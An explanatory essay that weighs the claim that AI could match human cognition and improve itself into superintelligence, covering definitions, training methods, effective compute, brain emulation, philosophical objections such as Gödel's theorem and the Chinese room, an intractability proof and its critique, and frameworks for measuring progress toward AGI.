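# Could AI match human cognition and improve its own programming? The claims, the evidence and the objections

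## What is claimed about superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "superintelligence" in a 2014 book, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No such system exists. Programs that beat the best Go players or predict the shapes of proteins do not qualify, because each does only one job.

Many AI researchers and company leaders think superintelligent systems are possible, and a good number expect them within a few years. Most have in mind the route that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which AI that matches human thinking can do the work of AI researchers and build AI that does that work better. Supporters hope this will lead to cures for most diseases. Critics fear mass unemployment or worse, and sceptics doubt that the process would get very far.

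### The steps of the claim

People often state the prediction in one breath, but it contains at least six separate claims:

1. A machine could match every aspect of human cognition.
2. Such a machine could do AI research, which is itself cognitive work.
3. Its research would produce better machines, and those would do better research.
4. The result would far exceed human ability.
5. Systems that capable would cure diseases and replace workers.
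6. All of this will happen soon.

The numbered steps might not happen in order, and some might not be needed. AI might take over AI research well before it matches people at everything else. Superintelligence might also arrive without a feedback loop. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI, which is the only route that needs the loop.

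Effects on work may not need superintelligence either. If AI abilities stopped improving tomorrow but the cost of running AI kept falling fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind consider a conservative rate, a workload that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Companies could then afford to automate a lot of work with the models they already have. Claims about medicine do assume more capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that AI could bring decades of scientific progress in years or months, including medical advances that drastically lengthen healthy life. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious, writing that even an AI far beyond human level would not be certain to cure ageing.

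### Who accepts which steps

The most prominent recent case for taking the whole chain seriously is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and many co-authors, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They argue that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, but developers can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel. Automating the work could therefore add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help to build their own successors. Chan, Winter and their co-authors think this could bring unprecedented scientific breakthroughs and large-scale disruption of labour, but they present it as a possibility rather than a forecast. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an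 "intelligence explosion"* that they also list things that could prevent it, including limits on computing power, tasks that resist automation and slow training runs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) and expects superintelligence by 2030.

Dan Williams, who writes on philosophy and politics, accepts the general direction of the argument. But Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, expects self-improvement to be slower than enthusiasts think, superintelligence to be patchier and less powerful, and its effects on the world to be more gradual. Williams sees nothing in human thought that machines couldn't in principle reproduce, and concedes that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive.

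The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam objects to the third step. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, is agnostic about the loop and doubts that it matters much in practice, because he thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without it.

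The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objects at an earlier step, arguing that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build something smarter than people, so the claim that machines will soon do it is pure speculation. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by the same standard nobody could ever foresee an invention, because anyone able to specify it would already have it. The reply seems right as far as it goes, since engineers built today's models without being able to specify the operations inside them. But Hattiangadi's objection still has some force against the word "soon", because it is hard to predict when something will be achieved if nobody knows what it requires.

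Everyone accepts that AI companies use AI throughout their research, but observers disagree about what this means. Some take it as a sign that full automation is on the way, and others regard it as a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers have always used. Experts discussed the question at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

### What the terms mean

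Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how many tasks and which people. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median person on most cognitive tasks. This leaves a gap in the argument that an AGI could improve itself, because the median person cannot do AI research, and a machine could be an AGI in this sense without being able to help design the next one. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because current models already surpass people at many tasks while failing at others, so the first system to reach the median on every task will be far above it on some.

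Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. Bostrom's compares a machine with human performance in general. DeepMind's requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. It limits these hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010 so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first. An AI that equalled a human expert in every field, and so knew more than any one person ever has, still wouldn't meet DeepMind's definition. People who disagree about whether superintelligence is near may therefore be using different definitions.

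Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then builds better AI still. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines it strictly, as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Genewein and colleagues include any process in which AI speeds up its own development, and by that definition weak forms have arguably begun. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and separated systems that improve against a fixed outside test from systems that also rewrite the test or the process by which they improve. Nearly all the papers concern the first kind, usually with a person auditing the results. Whether recursive self-improvement has started therefore depends on the definition, and a claim about it means little unless the speaker says how much of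 the work people still do.

An intelligence explosion, as GovAI uses the term, is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some economists and mathematicians mean something stricter, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years. If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, growth is still faster than any exponential, but the times add up without limit, so ability is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected this second kind of growth and that the first is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. No real quantity becomes infinite, but either pattern could produce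 an explosion in GovAI's sense before some physical limit slowed it.

### How developers make a model

Today's leading AI systems are large language models with additional training and software built around them. The core of each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

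In the first stage, pretraining, a training program shows the network passages from an enormous body of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The program compares these probabilities with the actual text, then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. It repeats this a vast number of times. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook requires chemistry as well as grammar, so the weights gradually come to encode a good deal of both.

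Pretraining yields a system that continues text. To get one that solves problems, developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, an automatic grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The tasks now extend far beyond mathematics. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a cross-border company buyout, for which a specialist firm hires an expert to design a simulated office with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of such environments. The method depends on the grader, though. Chen and colleagues found that training models on their own output works where someone can check the answers, as in code and mathematics,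 and degrades where nobody can. That is a real worry for AI research, where there is no known answer to check a choice of question against.

Finally, developers run the finished model as an agent, which need not change its weights. They place it inside ordinary software, called a harness or scaffolding, that supplies instructions, tools and a memory. The model reads the current state of the task and chooses an action, such as running a program. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it. This loop lets a system that only produces text spend hours fixing software or running an experiment.

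### What "its own programming" means

A neural network's capabilities come from several places, and an AI system can get at some of them far more easily than others. The phrase "improve its own programming" therefore fits neural networks poorly, because it suggests a program that rewrites its own source code.

| Part | What it is | How an AI system could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that hold the model's learned abilities | Mostly indirectly, through further training |
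| Training code | The programs that set up the network and adjust its weights | By editing them as it would any other software |
| Training data | Text, practice tasks and graders | By writing, solving, checking and filtering examples |
| Harness | Instructions, tools, memory and control software | By editing them, sometimes while it is running |

No programmer wrote the weights, and neither people nor AI systems can yet read and revise them line by line. But the harness consists of files that anyone, including the agent, can inspect, and Chen and colleagues call changes to it the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Data can matter as much as code. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by training on games it played against itself, while its underlying design stayed fixed.

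Better training code does not change the model that wrote it. Someone or something must run the training again, which usually produces a successor. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term is. The DeepMind researchers take the word to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, with no further philosophical implications. On that reading, what improves is a line of models together with the laboratory around it, and each turn of the loop can require a training run.

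Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves everything except the hardware. In the second, AI designs better chips, and in the third, AI and robots manufacture more of them. Claims about AI improving its own programming concern only the software loop, which needs no new factories.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power used to train models, run experiments and run finished models. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition program from 2012 has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which puts better hardware and better methods on one scale.

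Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. The next year it spends 2.5 times as much on hardware, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, so it has 375 units. Its researchers have also found methods that reach the same ability with a third of the compute, so the 375 units do what 1,125 would have done the year before. Effective compute has grown 11.25-fold, while physical compute has grown 3.75-fold. The DeepMind paper uses these growth rates and rounds the total down to tenfold a year. Each rate is uncertain. For example, the paper also cites an estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms, which would make the total 22.5-fold.

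Automated researchers could in principle increase the threefold gain from better methods without extra chips, although they would still need compute for their experiments. However, effective compute is an input and doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold annual growth in compute keeps ability rising by one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either outcome is possible, or anything in between.

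## Whether a machine could match all of human cognition in principle

The claim that a machine could match human cognition may mean that it would perform as well as people do, work the way a brain works, or have conscious experience. Meeting one of these standards does not necessarily mean meeting the others. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies as well as any accountant, but it uses a different method and presumably has no conscious experience.

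The argument about self-improvement requires only that AI perform as well as humans. If an AI system designs a better training method, the method works whether or not the system understood it in any deeper sense. Several famous objections to machine intelligence concern inner processes or consciousness, and these could be correct even if AI can do AI research.

At the start of the field, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their performance. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he thought the question "Can machines think?" too loose to answer, since defining its words by common usage would turn it into an opinion poll. He replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine that tries to pass for a person.

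Inner processes can still matter to performance, particularly in unfamiliar situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces them through the same internal causes. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, while an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that the memory was gone.

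### The case that it is possible

Turing's main argument rests on the universality of digital computers. A digital computer with enough memory can imitate any discrete-state machine, which is a machine that moves between distinct states according to fixed rules. If thinking is a process of that kind, an ordinary computer with enough memory and the right program can do it.

A brain is not obviously a discrete-state machine, because its voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a version that allows for this. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sees it, a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it doesn't matter whether the brain itself computes in steps. Put together, the case runs:

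1. The brain is a physical system whose parts interact according to laws.
2. A machine can reproduce the relevant workings of any such system closely enough.
3. A machine that reproduced the brain's relevant workings would behave much as a person does.
4. Therefore a machine could match human performance.

The evidence for the first premise is that every organ biologists have examined works this way. The third is nearly true by definition. Most of the difficulty is in the second, especially in the word "relevant". A weather model doesn't need to follow every molecule of air, and a model of a brain may not need to follow every molecule either, but nobody yet knows how much it can leave out.

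Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. One objection is that evolution may have been extremely lucky. We can't judge how lucky from our own case, because we could only have arisen on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. But even if the first brain arose by luck, that wouldn't prevent people from copying one that already exists.

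None of this shows how to build such a machine. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that every approach to AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected. He doubted that programmers would ever write an intelligent program directly, but saw brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning as possible routes. AI companies have since focused on machine learning.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would follow the numbered argument literally, by copying a brain into a computer and running it. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal, either with electrodes or by making the cells glow when active and filming them through a microscope. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its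 mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

A connectome doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, and electron microscopes pick up little of the chemistry. Modellers therefore write equations for the neurons. Some use a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, and others track the individual channels in the cell's membrane. They tune the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings. Then they run the model, preferably inside a simulated body so that its movements change what it senses, and compare the results with the real animal.

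Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far this had got by September 2025:

| Animal | Wiring map | Working models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of an adult female brain and a male central nervous system | Whole-brain models that predict the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading under way | Models of eye control and of responses to moving scenery |
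| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Detailed models of pieces of cortex |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Runs near human scale with simplified neurons, as tests of feasibility |

The worm is a difficult case for the second premise. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet when Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models of all these animals on ten dimensions, no model did well on every one. The most likely explanation seems to be that modellers have lacked data, though it could also be that something in a nervous system cannot be computed. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover roughly half of the worm's neurons and 80% of the larval zebrafish's, last minutes or hours, and are usually too slow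 to catch single firings. It is also unclear whether a faithful model needs hormones, signalling peptides and the glial cells that surround neurons. If a model with all of that still failed to behave like a worm, there would be good reason to doubt the second premise.

Emulating a human brain is a long way off. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish work. But even at $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are harder to trace than a zebrafish's. The images would fill at least two zettabytes (two trillion gigabytes) before compression. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. So emulation is mainly a reason to think that a machine could match human cognition, and it is a poor guide to how anyone will do it.

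### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that mathematics had refuted the second premise. He started from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system strong enough to do simple arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, it would have proved something false. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, and since that is what the formula states, the formula is true.

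Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. He reasoned that a machine is a formal system in physical form, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there must be a formula that it cannot produce as true but that we can see to be true.

The physicist Roger Penrose later gave a more careful version, which *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes step by step. Suppose a formal system F captures all of my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is the slightly larger system F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel formula for F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that formula, although it was supposed to include everything I could work out on the assumption that I am F, so that assumption must be false.

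Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as we can. To go further, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent, and Penrose has to know that his own reasoning is sound. Nobody could check either for a system complicated enough to describe a human brain, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* lists consistency first among the objections to Lucas.

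A second machine that takes the first one's consistency as an axiom can also prove the first one's Gödel formula. The second machine has an unprovable formula of its own, which a third could prove, and so on, but there is no reason to think people could continue this series for ever either. Gödel did not believe that his theorem alone ruled out a mechanical mind. *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, in a journal issue partly devoted to the dispute, calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse".

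Even if Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out only ordinary computers, not machines in general. Chalmers points out that Penrose regards the brain as a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no ordinary computer can imitate. Engineers could in principle build devices that use the same processes.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back characters that form excellent answers. To the people outside, the answers seem to come from a fluent speaker, but the person inside understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols by their form and has no access to what they mean.

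Defenders of machine understanding usually reply that the whole system of person, rules and notes understands Chinese, even if the person alone doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book and follow it mentally, and still wouldn't understand a word. Philosophers have argued about this ever since. Chalmers holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of a mind, but this is a separate philosophical claim that doesn't follow from the room's good answers.

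Whether AI could improve its own programming doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. Searle's story assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so it can't show that a machine would answer worse. A room that produced excellent chip designs would be just as useful and disruptive if it didn't understand them. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the possibility of AGI, lists the Chinese room beside Gödel's theorem among the challenges to computational theories of mind. The Chinese room does challenge those theories, but AGI defined by performance doesn't depend on them.

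The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply for every possible conversation. He argued that it would behave intelligently without being intelligent. No one could build it, because the table of replies would need more entries than the universe has atoms. This suggests that any real machine with the same range must use a cleverer method than lookup, though not necessarily the one a brain uses.

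The first premise would be false if consciousness were non-physical and affected what people do in ways that no machine could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but sees little evidence for the stronger claim that it also has such effects. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, because so little is known about the brain or consciousness.

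### Rules, common sense and bodies

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, thought researchers misunderstood intelligence. The programs of the time stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. Dreyfus argued that people mostly don't think this way. In his view, a skilled driver or chess player responds to the whole situation, and no list of rules captures what they know.

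The frame problem made the difficulty concrete. A robot that moves a cup has to work out that the cup's contents have moved too and the colour of the walls hasn't changed. In a large world, a program that checks every fact after every action would never reach its next action. People seem to notice at once what matters. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that any computation could do this in a reasonable time. But Guerzhoy (2026) observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that the problem is intractable only in its general form. Nobody maintains that people always solve it exactly, so a machine that missed relevant facts about as often as we do would be good enough.

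Dreyfus was largely right about systems of handwritten rules. His criticism applies less to neural networks, whose developers don't write down the rules of driving or conversation. Chalmers noted in 2010 that Dreyfus's position left room for such machines, because Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules but didn't deny that it is a mechanism.

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that intelligence grows out of having a body and acting in the world, an objection that applies to today's systems. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, whereas a language model has only been trained on text about weight. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that a system trained on text alone cannot in principle learn meaning.

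Guerzhoy separates two claims here. One is that meaning requires contact with the world by definition. A text-trained model would then lack it however good its answers are, so the dispute is again not about performance. The other is that text contains too little information for a model to learn how the world works. This could be true and would affect performance, but it is a claim about data that experiments can test. Developers could also add cameras, robots and simulated environments. Emulation researchers who accept that bodies matter treat them as something to include, as in the worm models. The embodied view is therefore a good reason to doubt that learning from text is enough, but a weaker reason to doubt that any machine could learn what text leaves out.

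### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four co-authors accept, at least for the sake of argument, that cognition is a form of computation. They deny that this makes cognition practical to build, and quote Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They set out to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow disproportionately as situations become more complex.

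In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and a program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. She has to find a program below some maximum size, and it need only behave in a human-like way slightly more often than chance.

In symbols, let s be a situation, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and let B(s) be the behaviours that people might show in s. The program A has to satisfy

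Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

where n measures how complex the situations are. If there are four possible behaviours and people would show only one of them, chance is 25% and the program has to do a little better than that. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations grow more complex, but no faster than one over some power of n. Dr. Ingenia's method needn't even work every time, as long as its probability of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

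The proof links her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in the puzzle is a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver has to say whether some small, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and is promised that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had proved the puzzle intractable, on standard assumptions.

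Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the puzzle's examples, test the resulting program on new ones and do this repeatedly. If the best program beat chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if no program did, one almost certainly doesn't. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI companies produce in the next few decades will be at best a decoy, which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend the result to single capacities such as language and reasoning. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* and predicted that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

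In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap between the theorem and the conclusion. In the informal account, Dr. Ingenia learns from human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on examples from *any* source that a computer can sample efficiently. The puzzle's bit strings have nothing to do with people. The theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

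To show what goes wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

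Real data have structure, and successful learning methods exploit it. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess. In photographs, edges form shapes and shapes form objects, and the networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to such patterns. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that its particular structure is hard to learn.

One possible repair is to note that people can follow almost any procedure, including encryption, whose output no learner can predict. But people have small working memories, so they carry out such procedures with pen and paper. If the training data include the intermediate steps they write down, learning may become easy. If the data leave out the secret key, the task is hopeless, but it is also hopeless for another person without the key.

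Guerzhoy's objection is hard to refute, but it leaves the practical question open. He argues that nobody has proved that a machine cannot learn human behaviour from data, but he does not try to show that one can.

Even a repaired theorem would be narrower than it seems, because it concerns only programs that learn to behave like people from examples of behaviour. A program can outperform people without resembling them, as the best chess programs do. Developers could also use other kinds of information, such as a brain scan or the scores from an automatic grader that rewards a model for correct answers whether or not a person would have given them.

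In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from natural history. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is computationally intractable, then either something extraordinarily improbable happened here or P ≠ NP, the standard assumption behind such intractability results, is false. (P ≠ NP means roughly that some problems whose answers are quick to check can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it.) The argument doesn't exclude the improbable event, because we can't tell how lucky evolution was, but it makes it harder to believe that no feasible process leads to human-level intelligence.

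### Why human ability need not be the limit

If a machine can match people, it would be a strange coincidence for human ability to be its upper limit. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and evolution selected them for survival and reproduction, not specifically for mathematics or chip design. Chalmers thinks human thinking is unlikely to be near the limits of what physics allows.

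Speed is the simplest advantage. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a brain does so much in parallel. Still, a machine that thought exactly as a person does, only ten times faster, would do ten years' thinking in one. Faster thinking isn't necessarily better, though, since someone who can't follow a proof in a week may not follow it in a year.

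The ability to copy a model may matter more. Raising and training a scientist takes over twenty years, and each new scientist has to start from the beginning. A copied model keeps everything the original learned, which is why GovAI can imagine millions of automated researchers. But identical copies share the same blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake.

Machines can also have much larger memories. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once and forget most of what they read, while engineers can keep adding storage to a computer. The extra memory helps only if the system can find the relevant item and use it well.

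Quality of thought is harder to argue about. Chalmers argues that most ways of building a human-level machine would be easy to extend to produce greater intelligence. If training produced the machine, developers could improve the training method or train for longer. Brain emulation is an exception, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy cleverer than the original. Chalmers notes that human reproduction can't be extended in this way either.

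A sceptic can answer that human intelligence might be at or near a peak, either because no much better way of thinking exists or because no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones. Chalmers finds this implausible but can't rule it out. Another worry is that models trained on human writing will level off at the writers' ability. That may be true of pure imitation, but systems that learn from results, as AlphaZero did, needn't have this limit. However, much of science and business lacks results as clear as a win in a board game.

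It is also doubtful that intelligence is a single quantity that can increase. A person can be very good at algebra and bad at judging people, and the correlations between human abilities may not hold in machines. Chalmers therefore restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires an ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability. Increases in that ability must also lead to increases in others we care about. He expects this to happen more readily for scientific ability than for happiness. Even if both conditions hold, each gain might make the next one smaller, so a machine could pass human level without going far beyond it.

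## How current AI compares with human cognition

To check whether AI matches people at every kind of thinking, researchers need a list of the kinds, a test for each one, and results from people who took the same tests. Nobody has all three yet. AI companies mostly report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and the best benchmarks cover areas such as coding, mathematics and factual knowledge. A model could score very well on all of these and still be unable to remember a conversation from the day before.

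### Giving AI the tests that psychologists give people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It lists ten abilities, worth 10 percentage points each, adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists derived the theory's broad abilities from over a century of mental tests by looking at which scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

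| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
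| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is made up of narrower ones that have their own points. For example, GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning. Two were for induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples. The third was for adaptation, which requires a model to work out an unstated sorting rule when told only whether each guess was right.

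A score of 100% would describe someone who had mastered everything on the list, which is probably more than most graduates could manage. GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of people, because nobody gave the whole set of tests to a sample of people. Graders also judge the answers by hand against descriptions of the tasks, so two graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues list scores for only these two models on the definition's website, which leaves no comparable figure for the models of late 2026.

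*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this one highly because it fixes its ten abilities in advance, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones its model fails. But the paper also notes that the definition leaves out the ability to act independently and doesn't make clear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

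### Why an average can hide a missing ability

An AI could score 90% on this scale while scoring zero for long-term memory storage, because strengths in other abilities can offset that weakness in the average. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. A mathematician who forgot each day's work overnight, for example, would not get far with a problem that took a month. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

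Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, the generalised mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. For two scores of 90 and 10, M(p) is 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 (the geometric mean, which the formula approaches as p approaches 0) and 18 at p = −1. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

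A small gain in the weakest ability then has a large effect. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from about 16% to 54%. The 24% figure is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how zeros are handled. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. Replacing them with 1% would have given GPT-5 a geometric mean of nearly 40% instead of 16%.

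How much a missing ability matters depends on the job, so no formula can settle it. An AI that does research could do without a sense of rhythm, but it would be seriously handicapped if it couldn't retain what it had learned from a month of failed experiments.

### DeepMind's framework

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text and movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. They add problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others. They would measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware.

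The main advance is the comparison with people. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them, and work out what share of the people the system beat on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning, and DeepMind's researchers would report the result for each faculty rather than an average. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each one. Even a system that beat 99% on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample contains every human talent.

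This is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with invented profiles because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

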